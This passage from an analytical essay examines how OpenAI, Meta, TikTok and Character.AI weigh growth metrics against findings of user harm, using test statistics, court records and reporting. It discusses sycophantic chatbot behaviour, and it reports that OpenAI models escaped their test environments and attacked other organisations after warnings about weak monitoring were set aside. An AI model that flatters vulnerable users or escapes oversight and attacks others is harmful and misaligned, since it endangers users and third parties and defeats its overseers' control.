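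The employees who spoke anonymously may have wanted to seem farsighted, and OpenAI had its reputation to protect. The employees' account of how strong the warning was seems somewhat more likely, because several people gave it and it includes a specific detail that OpenAI could have denied.

### Why the statistics favor growth

Usage data would have had an advantage even if OpenAI had been counting signs of harm in the same A/B test. To plan such a test, a company chooses a significance level and a power. At 5% significance, the test will report a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. If *p*₁ is the rate in the old version's group and *p*₂ the rate in the new version's group, each group needs about

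*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of users needed.

| What changes | Old version | New version | Needed for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return daily | 50% | 51% | 39,000 users |
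| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.084% | 616,000 users |
| Replies that are sycophantic | 10% | 15% | 680 replies |

The 0.07% is OpenAI's estimate for a week in 2025, and the other rates are invented. Detecting the 20% rise in harm in the second row takes nearly 16 times as many users as detecting the 2% rise in daily return. With 39,000 users in each group, the company would expect to flag about 27 people on the old version and 33 on the new one. A gap of six people could easily be luck, and the test would find a significant increase only about one time in ten. Across 800 million weekly users, the same rise would be another 112,000 people.

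A team that sizes its test to measure growth will usually get a clear result on growth but find "no significant difference" in rare harms, even when a harm is real. What it should do next depends on whether supporters of the launch must show that it is safe or objectors must show that it is harmful.

If OpenAI releases a new version unless the test shows harm, this harmful version passes nine times out of ten. If OpenAI instead waits until the test has ruled out a rise of 0.014 percentage points, the same data would lead it to hold the version back. Even if exactly 0.07% of each group showed signs of psychosis or mania, the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data, would include a rise of 0.037 points, or nearly 300,000 people. To give a harmless version an 80% chance of passing under the second rule, the company would need about 560,000 users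 in each group.

The first rule requires a much larger experiment from the employee who suspects harm, while the second requires it from the team that wants to launch. The second rule makes more sense for a large company, because the launch team can usually enlarge a test and a worried tester usually can't. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so two groups of 616,000 would together have been about 0.25% of them. If the new version did cause the harm in the table, the larger test would affect about 86 people before the company found out.

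Requiring proof of safety delays good updates, including ones that would reduce harm, and a start-up with 50,000 users could never meet the standard. As a compromise, a company could act on weaker evidence of harm than it requires for growth. If it accepted false alarms on one in five harmless versions, it would need about 222,000 users in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the rise.

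The last row of the table suggests an easier approach. Harm to users may be rare, but the behavior that contributes to it is often common, and a company can measure that behavior by grading a few hundred replies before any user sees the model. For HH, the missing sycophancy test therefore mattered more than the size of the A/B test. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, the former head of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing argued that the missing test was only part of the problem and asked what it would have shown. If OpenAI had found that HH flattered people in 15% of replies instead of 10%, someone would still have had to decide whether that was too much.

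### Guardrail metrics and stopping rules

A company can make that decision in advance by using a guardrail metric, a measure that a new version must not worsen by more than a set amount, however well it does on the main target. For example, OpenAI could have required that an update's rate of sycophantic replies be no more than two percentage points above the current version's. HH would then have had to meet that limit as well as bring more users back each day.

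A company that sets 20 guardrail metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will see at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless launches if the metrics are independent. Staff will get used to explaining alarms away, including real ones. It is better to choose a few metrics that can stop a launch and use the rest for information. If a guardrail allows each update to be two points worse than the last, five updates can add up to a ten-point decline, so the company should compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

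Stopping rules specify when a company will end a test or withdraw a release early. They matter partly because people tend to look at results before a test is over. If a team checks five times at regular intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The team should therefore wait for the planned end before claiming an improvement in retention, or demand stronger evidence at each early check. It can reasonably stop on weaker evidence if the concern is harm, because resuming a test is easier than undoing harm to people.

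OpenAI moved HH from a small test to everyone in about a day, then relied on complaints and its own monitoring to find the problem. Releasing it to 1% of users, then 10%, with a written condition for rolling it back at each stage, would have exposed far fewer people. But a staged release only catches problems that appear quickly or that the company has decided to measure. Users would have been much slower to notice a gradual increase in dependence than the absurd flattery, which they noticed within hours.

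### What became of the promise to block launches

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Its next major model, GPT-5, became ChatGPT's default in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that outside experts considered it safer.

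OpenAI launched the August version of GPT-5 without the two tests most relevant to vulnerable users, one for emotional reliance and one for signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that neither test existed at the time. When OpenAI later ran them on that model, the model's answers met the company's standards in only 27% of the psychosis and mania conversations, compared with 93% after an update on October 3. The tests are deliberately hard, but OpenAI could not have blocked the August launch over a problem it wasn't yet testing for.

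The October update also shows why a rule against any deterioration would be too strict. On a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the model made something up in 52% of its answers, up from 49% before the update. OpenAI had said hallucination could block a launch, but it was almost certainly right to accept slightly more of it in exchange for much better answers to people in crisis.

By November, when it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made both new tests part of its standard safety review before release, which fulfilled an important part of its promise. But a test can be part of a review without anyone having to act on the result. OpenAI released the faster of the two new models even though, as it disclosed in the GPT-5.1 safety report, that model did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version, though better than the August one. OpenAI had also begun measuring bad responses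 to sensitive conversations during A/B tests, and these measurements seemed to show a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence.

Those live measurements are a real improvement on April, when the company didn't take any. They also have the problem shown in the table, since rare events produce wide margins of error. OpenAI had two uncertain, conflicting results and no published rule for which should prevail. The regression may have been too small to matter, but an outsider can't tell whether a larger one would have stopped the launch.

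A similar question came up in July 2026 with GPT-Live, a set of voice models. OpenAI reported that the main model's score on a test of emotional reliance, built from difficult prompts, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but that the change was not statistically significant. A fall of that size would be significant with roughly 270 prompts per model if each prompt counts once, so the test was presumably smaller. A test with fewer than 270 prompts would miss a real six-point fall more than half the time. OpenAI was right not to claim that the model had become worse, but the result is weak evidence that it hadn't. Running more prompts would be sensible and would cost very little.

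OpenAI has continued to expand its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, covers a mental health benchmark, conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers, and the models' performance in cases that users have flagged. These tests give OpenAI's staff better evidence when they argue over a launch. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that a poor score on any of them kept a chatbot model from release.

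Outside testers have found problems in features that OpenAI presented as safety improvements. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising stronger protections and alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. Researchers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They found that the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up, but other protections failed and some had become worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents and received no alerts. The institute publishes its ratings to influence companies and parents, but a missing alert is fairly easy to verify, and OpenAI could have found the same failure by setting up a few accounts.

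### Code Orange and the return of a warmer ChatGPT

Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o disliked the safer GPT-5. They found it colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Others disliked it for unrelated reasons, such as faults in the router, the software that chose which model answered each question. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company restored a model with a known sycophancy problem because customers asked for it, though only for those who chose to use it.

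In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users would be able to choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had already promised this choice in April, in its first statement on the rollback, when the complaint was that ChatGPT was too flattering, so offering it was not necessarily a retreat from safety under commercial pressure. The choice also helps users who find flattery irritating, but the people most at risk from a validating chatbot may be the most likely to pick one.

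The same month, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

A few small gains in retention can be enough to meet such a goal. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users came back on a given day, a change that raised the share from 50% to 51% would produce 2% more daily users, and three such changes would exceed the target. A tester who wanted to block one of those launches would be asking colleagues to give up two-fifths of the growth they needed by the end of the year, and nothing in the May promise protects the tester from that pressure.

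The memo doesn't show that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe to reach the target. The company could have pursued the target with faster answers or better search, and it was adding mental health tests at the same time. OpenAI usually publishes weekly rather than daily figures, so outsiders can't easily check whether it reached the target. Altman was still treating competition as the urgent problem in December, when he called a "Code Red" to improve ChatGPT.

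Daily use may have been a major factor in OpenAI's decision that month to stop automatically routing free users' harder questions to its slower reasoning models. According to an unnamed source cited by The Decoder, the router had reduced the number of daily active users because those models could take minutes to respond. Altman had said earlier that the router raised the share of free users using reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Ending the routing also saved money, and OpenAI cited user feedback as a reason. People may have preferred a quick answer, so falling use was useful evidence in this case, though it didn't show whether the quick answers were as good.

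### The plan for adult content

Altman's October announcement also included erotic conversations for adults, which reopened an old dispute at OpenAI. In 2020, employees had argued over Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology and whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested OpenAI's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues agreed with her that the arrangement was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

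The argument for lifting the ban is reasonable, since sexual content is legal for adults in many places and a company that refuses to provide it is making a moral choice for its customers. But OpenAI announced the feature first and said it would then ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

The council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The objection went beyond explicit text, since a chatbot that someone treats as a lover has more influence over them in a crisis and may make them less willing to turn to anyone else. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the council included experts in psychology and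 neuroscience. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had delayed the feature but was still exploring it.

OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages misjudged about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so if that rate held for all of them, about 12 million could have gained access to the feature. This finding was harder to dispute than the council's warning, because OpenAI had promised to limit the feature to adults and its own test showed that it couldn't yet do so.

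In March 2026, after two delays, OpenAI put its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT on hold indefinitely, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported. The company wanted to wait for long-term research. The latest account, a Brazilian article from September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), reports that the feature still has no launch date and the existing restrictions remain in force.

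This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up likely use because of a warning about users' welfare. It decided before anyone was hurt and while the evidence was incomplete, as its May promise seemed to require. But investors also objected, so the council's unanimous opposition did not end the plan by itself. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, cites both reputational and societal concerns. Shelving the feature may therefore have been good for business too. OpenAI has not said what the long-term research would have to show before it tried again.

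### Character.AI's limits and OpenAI's security warnings

Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, even though long conversations with invented characters were the main reason to use the app. It did so after the mother of a 14-year-old who had died sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged his suicidal impulses. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) praised the restrictions as "a bold move" and noted that young users filled forums with posts grieving the change, some saying they had lost the only "person" who listened to them.

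That grief suggests that some teenagers had become dependent on the app, which supports the restrictions. But it also suggests that the app gave them something they weren't getting elsewhere, and losing it may have left a few of them worse off. A careful company would have phased out access and followed up with the heaviest users. Character.AI did phase out access, at least over a few weeks. It acted without waiting for proof that the chats were harmful, and a trial that deliberately exposed minors to a suspected danger would have been hard to defend.

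A release date, like a usage figure, can outweigh a warning. In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations. The reporting doesn't establish that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented this. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

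Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that staff had raised security concerns with top executives and the board even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security.

In the security case, the employees made their argument privately and could not delay the tests. Character.AI was facing a lawsuit when it acted, and OpenAI's investors had joined the objections to adult content. These three cases fit the idea that a warning has more influence when someone outside management can penalize the company for ignoring it, though they are too few to prove it. OpenAI eventually paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese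 summary of the Times report. By then the attacks had set off a worldwide debate about AI safety, and continuing on schedule would also have hurt the company.

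## What companies do with findings of harm

OpenAI's testers were able to object to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, before its release, but many findings of harm are never raised before a release. Staff may not ask whether a product causes harm, the answer may not reach anyone with the power to act, the company may keep it from the public, or managers may read it and leave the product unchanged. Concern for growth or legal risk can affect the outcome at any of these points.

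Social media companies have the fullest record of how companies handle findings of harm. Meta's is the most complete because school districts and state governments have obtained its internal documents through lawsuits. Meta is therefore easier to judge than its rivals, but it did not necessarily behave worse. The plaintiffs also chose which passages of the documents to quote.

### The study Meta stopped

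In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury, which measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta allege that the company then called off further work and did not publish the result, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

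According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, Meta claimed internally that an "existing media narrative" had influenced the results of its study on social media and mental health. One of its researchers wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's conduct.

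A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study, called Mercury, because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). In a longer answer quoted by Legal Reader, he said Mercury was a pilot to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect quitting to help. He said that it couldn't and that Meta therefore went no further.

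The flaw is real, since participants know they have given up Facebook. But Zhao and colleagues published an experiment with the same flaw, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks. Meta could also have asked people beforehand whether they expected to feel better, then checked whether only those people improved. If the pilot had found no improvement even though people expected it, the result would have reassured Meta and given it a strong reason to publish.

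The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to a Reuters excerpt in Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Meta's managers may have believed this if they sincerely thought the Mercury study was worthless, but Congress could not judge the study for itself because it had never seen it.

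### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over four documents, then demanded them back, arguing that they contained confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them and ruled against Meta on October 23, 2025 (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*).

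The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023 and show researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers. In two, the lawyers advised removing passages that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth a presentation to executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

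In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) wrote that the ruling showed Meta's "leaders" pressuring researchers. Williams attributed the pressure to lawyers, not executives. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice in order to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

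Two California courts examined the same documents and let Meta keep the advice confidential. According to Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026), the federal court found that Meta had destroyed nothing because it still had the versions from before and after the advice. Staff apparently never made the changes discussed in the first two documents, but they did edit the slides in the fourth. The court ordered Meta to give the plaintiffs the earlier versions. In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused Meta's request to overturn Williams's orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

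The courts were deciding what the plaintiffs could read, not how the advice affected the research. A lawyer can compare saved drafts years later, but those drafts don't help an executive who sees only the final slides.

The business groups NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended this kind of legal advice in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), arguing that lawyers routinely flag imprecise wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. A lawyer who changes "Instagram causes depression" to "heavy users are more often depressed" may be making a report more accurate. But the same lawyer may also remove a well-supported result because an investigator might read it, which makes the report less accurate.

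### What reached the head of Instagram

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified on August 25, 2026, in a trial over claims by four states that Meta designed its apps to addict children. A lawyer for Colorado asked him about messages between employees who were preparing a presentation for him on the problematic content teenagers saw. The employees referred to advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would see because of his "litigation exposure", according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The presentation appears to be the one in the fourth D.C. document.

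Bell (2026) reported in *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* that Mosseri said this was news to him. Mosseri added that it made sense for the people preparing the presentation to want it to be accurate. Asked whether a product designer would know better than a lawyer what data he needed, he agreed that a lawyer would be the "less qualified designer".

Meta had a legal reason to keep such data from him. It argued in the same litigation that even if some employees thought its products were addictive, the court could not attribute their knowledge to the executives who publicly denied it. That defense is stronger the less the executives have seen. The judge rejected it before trial in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), citing evidence that the executives may have known themselves. For example, Mark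 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, received an email in 2019 with statistics on problematic use, and Mosseri was copied on it. The judge had to read the evidence in the states' favor at that stage, and Meta settled before the jury could decide, paying 29 states $17.1 billion, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported.

The order also quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation in which 56% of teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The presentation called problematic use a "driver of churn", meaning a reason people leave. Presenting harm as a loss of users may be the best way to get a growth team's attention, but it gives the company no reason to help harmed users who stay.

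### The break reminder few teenagers used

In 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, an opt-in feature that suggested people pause after using the app for a set time. At one point, only 1.8% of teenagers used it. Around the launch, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of the people who used the feature kept it on. Both figures could be correct. If 18 out of 1,000 teenagers turn on the feature and 90% of them keep it on, about 16 still have it. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure.

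George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team proposed turning the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, because people mostly leave default settings alone. Management refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. He also said he was told that the team existed mainly to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits.

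Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024, about a year after the states sued. Mosseri said he wished Meta had fixed the problem sooner, but that the reminder was one of many features and no single feature would solve it. Volichenko's is only one account, and he left unhappy with the company. But Meta's later decision shows that his team's proposal was practical. The metrics he mentioned are also the most specific explanation anyone has given for the delay.

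### The safety change TikTok withheld

In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop showing people one harmful video after another. It kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how reliably an app holds its users, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

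One user on the old version was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed his account in March 2023, after journalists asked about teenagers' safety. It found that 73% of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness, and that almost 10% broke TikTok's rules. The reviewers wrote that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". This doesn't establish that the old feed caused his death or that the new one would have prevented it.

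TikTok told Bloomberg that it invests significantly in safety and removes content that breaks its rules, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). The statement does not explain the company's test, which withheld safety features from some users. Two senators asked TikTok why it had included minors in the test.

A holdout group can be scientifically sound. TikTok could not have been certain that the change would work, since a filter for sad videos might also hide videos by people who had recovered. If everyone had received the new feed at once, a later fall in harmful viewing might have been due to the school holidays. A random holdout group rules out such explanations. People who don't know which feed they have also can't feel better just because they expect to, which is the problem Meta said led it to end Project Mercury. Medical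 researchers compare treatments similarly, but they normally ask for consent, and in large trials an independent committee can recommend stopping early.

TikTok's test is hard to defend by those standards. Suppose 1% of people on the old feed saw mostly harmful videos and the new feed cut this to 0.8%. A test with about 35,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the formula used earlier for launches. TikTok's holdout group was more than 400 times that size. A year-long holdout can detect slow effects, but that doesn't justify including minors or 15 million people.

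The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. A company may reasonably want to know how a safety change affects its business, but if TikTok was going to keep the change regardless, it had little reason to make millions of people wait while it measured that effect. If it might have dropped the change because people used the app less, it was willing to give up their protection for growth.

New York's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that the company ran secret "ghost" and "placebo" tests on thousands of children and teenagers, according to unsealed documents reported in October 2026 by The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) reported that some of them received safety features that did not work while TikTok measured engagement and advertising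 revenue, and that TikTok disputes the allegations. If the allegations are true, these tests were worse than an ordinary holdout, because the children had asked for protection and believed they had it, whereas patients in a drug trial know they might get a placebo.

### How OpenAI looks for harm

No lawsuit has yet made public a comparable set of internal research from an AI company, so there is much less evidence. In March 2025, more than two years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI was still not searching conversations for signs of distress. It had the data and was publishing estimates by October, so it could probably have started much earlier.

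The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. But no team could read them all. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations. If one reviewer could read 1,000 conversations a week, OpenAI would need 1,200 reviewers to read just one conversation from each of those people.

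Software therefore has to do most of the searching, and people are most useful for checking samples of what it flags and what it misses. If the group is too small even for that, OpenAI can't know how reliable its estimates are. Adding reviewers also reduces privacy. One person who did this work said she felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

### Researchers who left

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to emotional reliance and mental distress. WIRED reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year, and she later joined Anthropic. She did not publicly blame OpenAI for her departure, so it is not evidence that anyone suppressed her work, but the company lost a senior person in that field.

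Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, explained why in a parting message. According to WIRED, he wrote that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Others told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. Building solutions is a sensible aim, but a company can do so and still publish the research.

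Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's study of conversations that risked undermining users' judgment, wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic. He did not describe any finding that Anthropic had hidden or ignored.

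People change jobs for many reasons, and those who leave satisfied rarely publish letters about it. Cunningham's is the most informative of these complaints because it concerns what a research team could publish, which other employees can confirm or deny.

### Small grants without data

OpenAI also pays outsiders to study harm. In December 2025, it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps called this "grantwashing", their term for giving researchers token sums while withholding the information they need. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's largest. Matias and Epps compared OpenAI's offer to Meta's 2019 grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying safety and well-being on Instagram.

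Matias and Epps argue that underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, which let a company say the science is uncertain. They also say that bereaved families they have approached refuse to talk to scientists who take money from the companies the families blame. They don't claim to know OpenAI's intentions, but they think the damage is the same whether or not the company means to cause it.

Small grants can still pay for useful work. Vecchione and colleagues learned a good deal from 18 people, and $100,000 would pay for many interviews or a new test of model behavior. But it would not pay for an experiment large enough to detect very small changes in loneliness. That would take roughly 78,000 people, and paying each of them the $80 bonus that Zhao and colleagues offered would cost more than $6 million. OpenAI could run the comparison within its ordinary product tests for far less, so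 access to data matters more than the size of the grants.

Outsiders have few other ways to get the data. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out that researchers can see what a social network shows the public, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. He also describes platforms withdrawing access they had given voluntarily. In 2021, for example, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

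Matias and Epps propose that AI companies spend 3 to 5% of their research budgets on independent safety science. The Human Genome Project set aside a similar share for research on ethics, law and society. The proposal would solve the shortage of money, but not the conflict of interest unless someone other than the companies chose the projects. It also wouldn't help much unless researchers also had data.

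### Whether funding affects results

The best evidence that a sponsor's interests affect published results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference.

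A sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything by choosing a flattering comparison, such as a waiting list instead of a human partner. It can also choose which studies to publish. Suppose a feature harms people and a company runs ten studies, each with a 50% chance of detecting the harm. About five will miss it. If the company publishes only those, it will mislead readers even though each study is reported accurately.

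Social media research has similar ties to industry. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that half of the studies in leading journals had authors with industry ties through funding, collaboration or past employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Studies with ties tended to focus less on the effects of a platform's own features. This is only a correlation, and scientists who already preferred other topics may have been more willing to work with the companies. But researchers in a field can gradually neglect the most uncomfortable questions even if every study is accurate.

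### Findings that companies published anyway

AI companies have also published results they could have withheld. OpenAI and MIT reported that heavy ChatGPT users ended up lonelier, and researchers led by Anthropic showed that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. OpenAI disclosed how many of its users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, although it was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Outsiders could not have produced any of these findings on the same scale.

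AI companies published many of their least flattering figures alongside an improvement. OpenAI revealed the August GPT-5's poor results on psychosis and mania when it had a much better version to report, and it published its estimates of distress with an update to the model. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.5's weak score for correcting sycophantic conversations in the same post as a large drop in overall sycophancy. Publishing a problem with its solution is responsible, but if companies wait for a solution, users don't hear about the problem while they are most exposed to it.

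OpenAI has sometimes disclosed problems without announcing a fix. It reported that one GPT-5.1 model did slightly worse on mental health than its predecessor, and that a voice model scored worse on emotional reliance. These disclosures are better signs of openness than those that come with a fix, although both declines were small.

### Whether exposure teaches companies not to look

Publishing findings of harm can hurt the company that does it. After OpenAI released estimates of how many of its users were in distress, Windows Central ran a headline about the company's "staggering mental health crisis". A rival that had never counted its distressed users would have had no figures to report. If courts and journalists punish only the companies that investigate harm, other companies will learn to avoid investigating it.

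The Meta documents partly support this argument. The first of the four is dated November 12, 2022, about five weeks after the federal litigation began, and the lawyers' advice was explicitly about legal risk. But fear of those lawsuits can't explain why Meta stopped Project Mercury in 2020. The 2023 presentation also shows that Meta kept studying teenagers after the litigation began. A company that wants teenagers as customers needs to understand them, and one internal document quoted by the federal court described their sensitivity to dopamine as presenting "opportunities".

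Companies can also respond to legal risk by hiding research instead of stopping it. In *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, Law360 reported that plaintiffs suing Meta complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" at the company, citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The judge ordered Meta to review its claims of confidentiality over 300 documents. The Daily Journal reported that she had earlier ruled that Meta could not broadly use privilege to stop Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, though she questioned whether his testimony was relevant.

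An example with invented numbers shows which penalties would discourage research. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a feature harms users. A study costs $5 million and always gives the right answer, and fixing the feature would cost $100 million in lost growth. If the company never studies the feature and it is harmful, outsiders have a 20% chance of proving the harm, and that proof would cost the company $200 million. If the company finds the harm and buries the result, its own files raise the chance of proof to 50% and the cost to $400 million.

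| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study the feature | 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 | $12 million |
| Study it and fix any harm | 5 + 0.3 × 100 | $35 million |
| Study it and bury any harm | 5 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 | $65 million |

Not looking is the cheapest choice, as critics of exposure would predict. But leniency toward companies that bury results would not change this. Even if burying a finding carried no more risk than never having looked, the third choice would still cost $17 million. A company might choose it if the research had other uses, such as improving the product's appeal, but users would be no safer.

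Studying the feature would become the cheapest choice if outsiders had a 60% chance of proving the harm instead of 20%. Not studying it would then cost $36 million, slightly more than studying and fixing it. A penalty of $600 million instead of $200 million would have the same effect. This assumes that burying the result would still cost at least as much as it does in the table.

The argument against exposure is much stronger for companies that find a problem and fix it. The table assumes they pay no penalty, but a plaintiff could use the study to show that the company knew about the harm while it was still working on a fix. If that added $50 million to the cost of fixing the feature, the cost of the second choice would rise to $50 million, and the company would again do better not to look. Courts and journalists can reduce this risk by asking how quickly a company acted after it learned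 of the harm. By that standard, OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its estimates alongside a fix. Meta would have to explain why it took until late 2024 to turn on a break reminder that its own team had recommended by 2023.

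## Boards, trusts and safety vetoes inside the company

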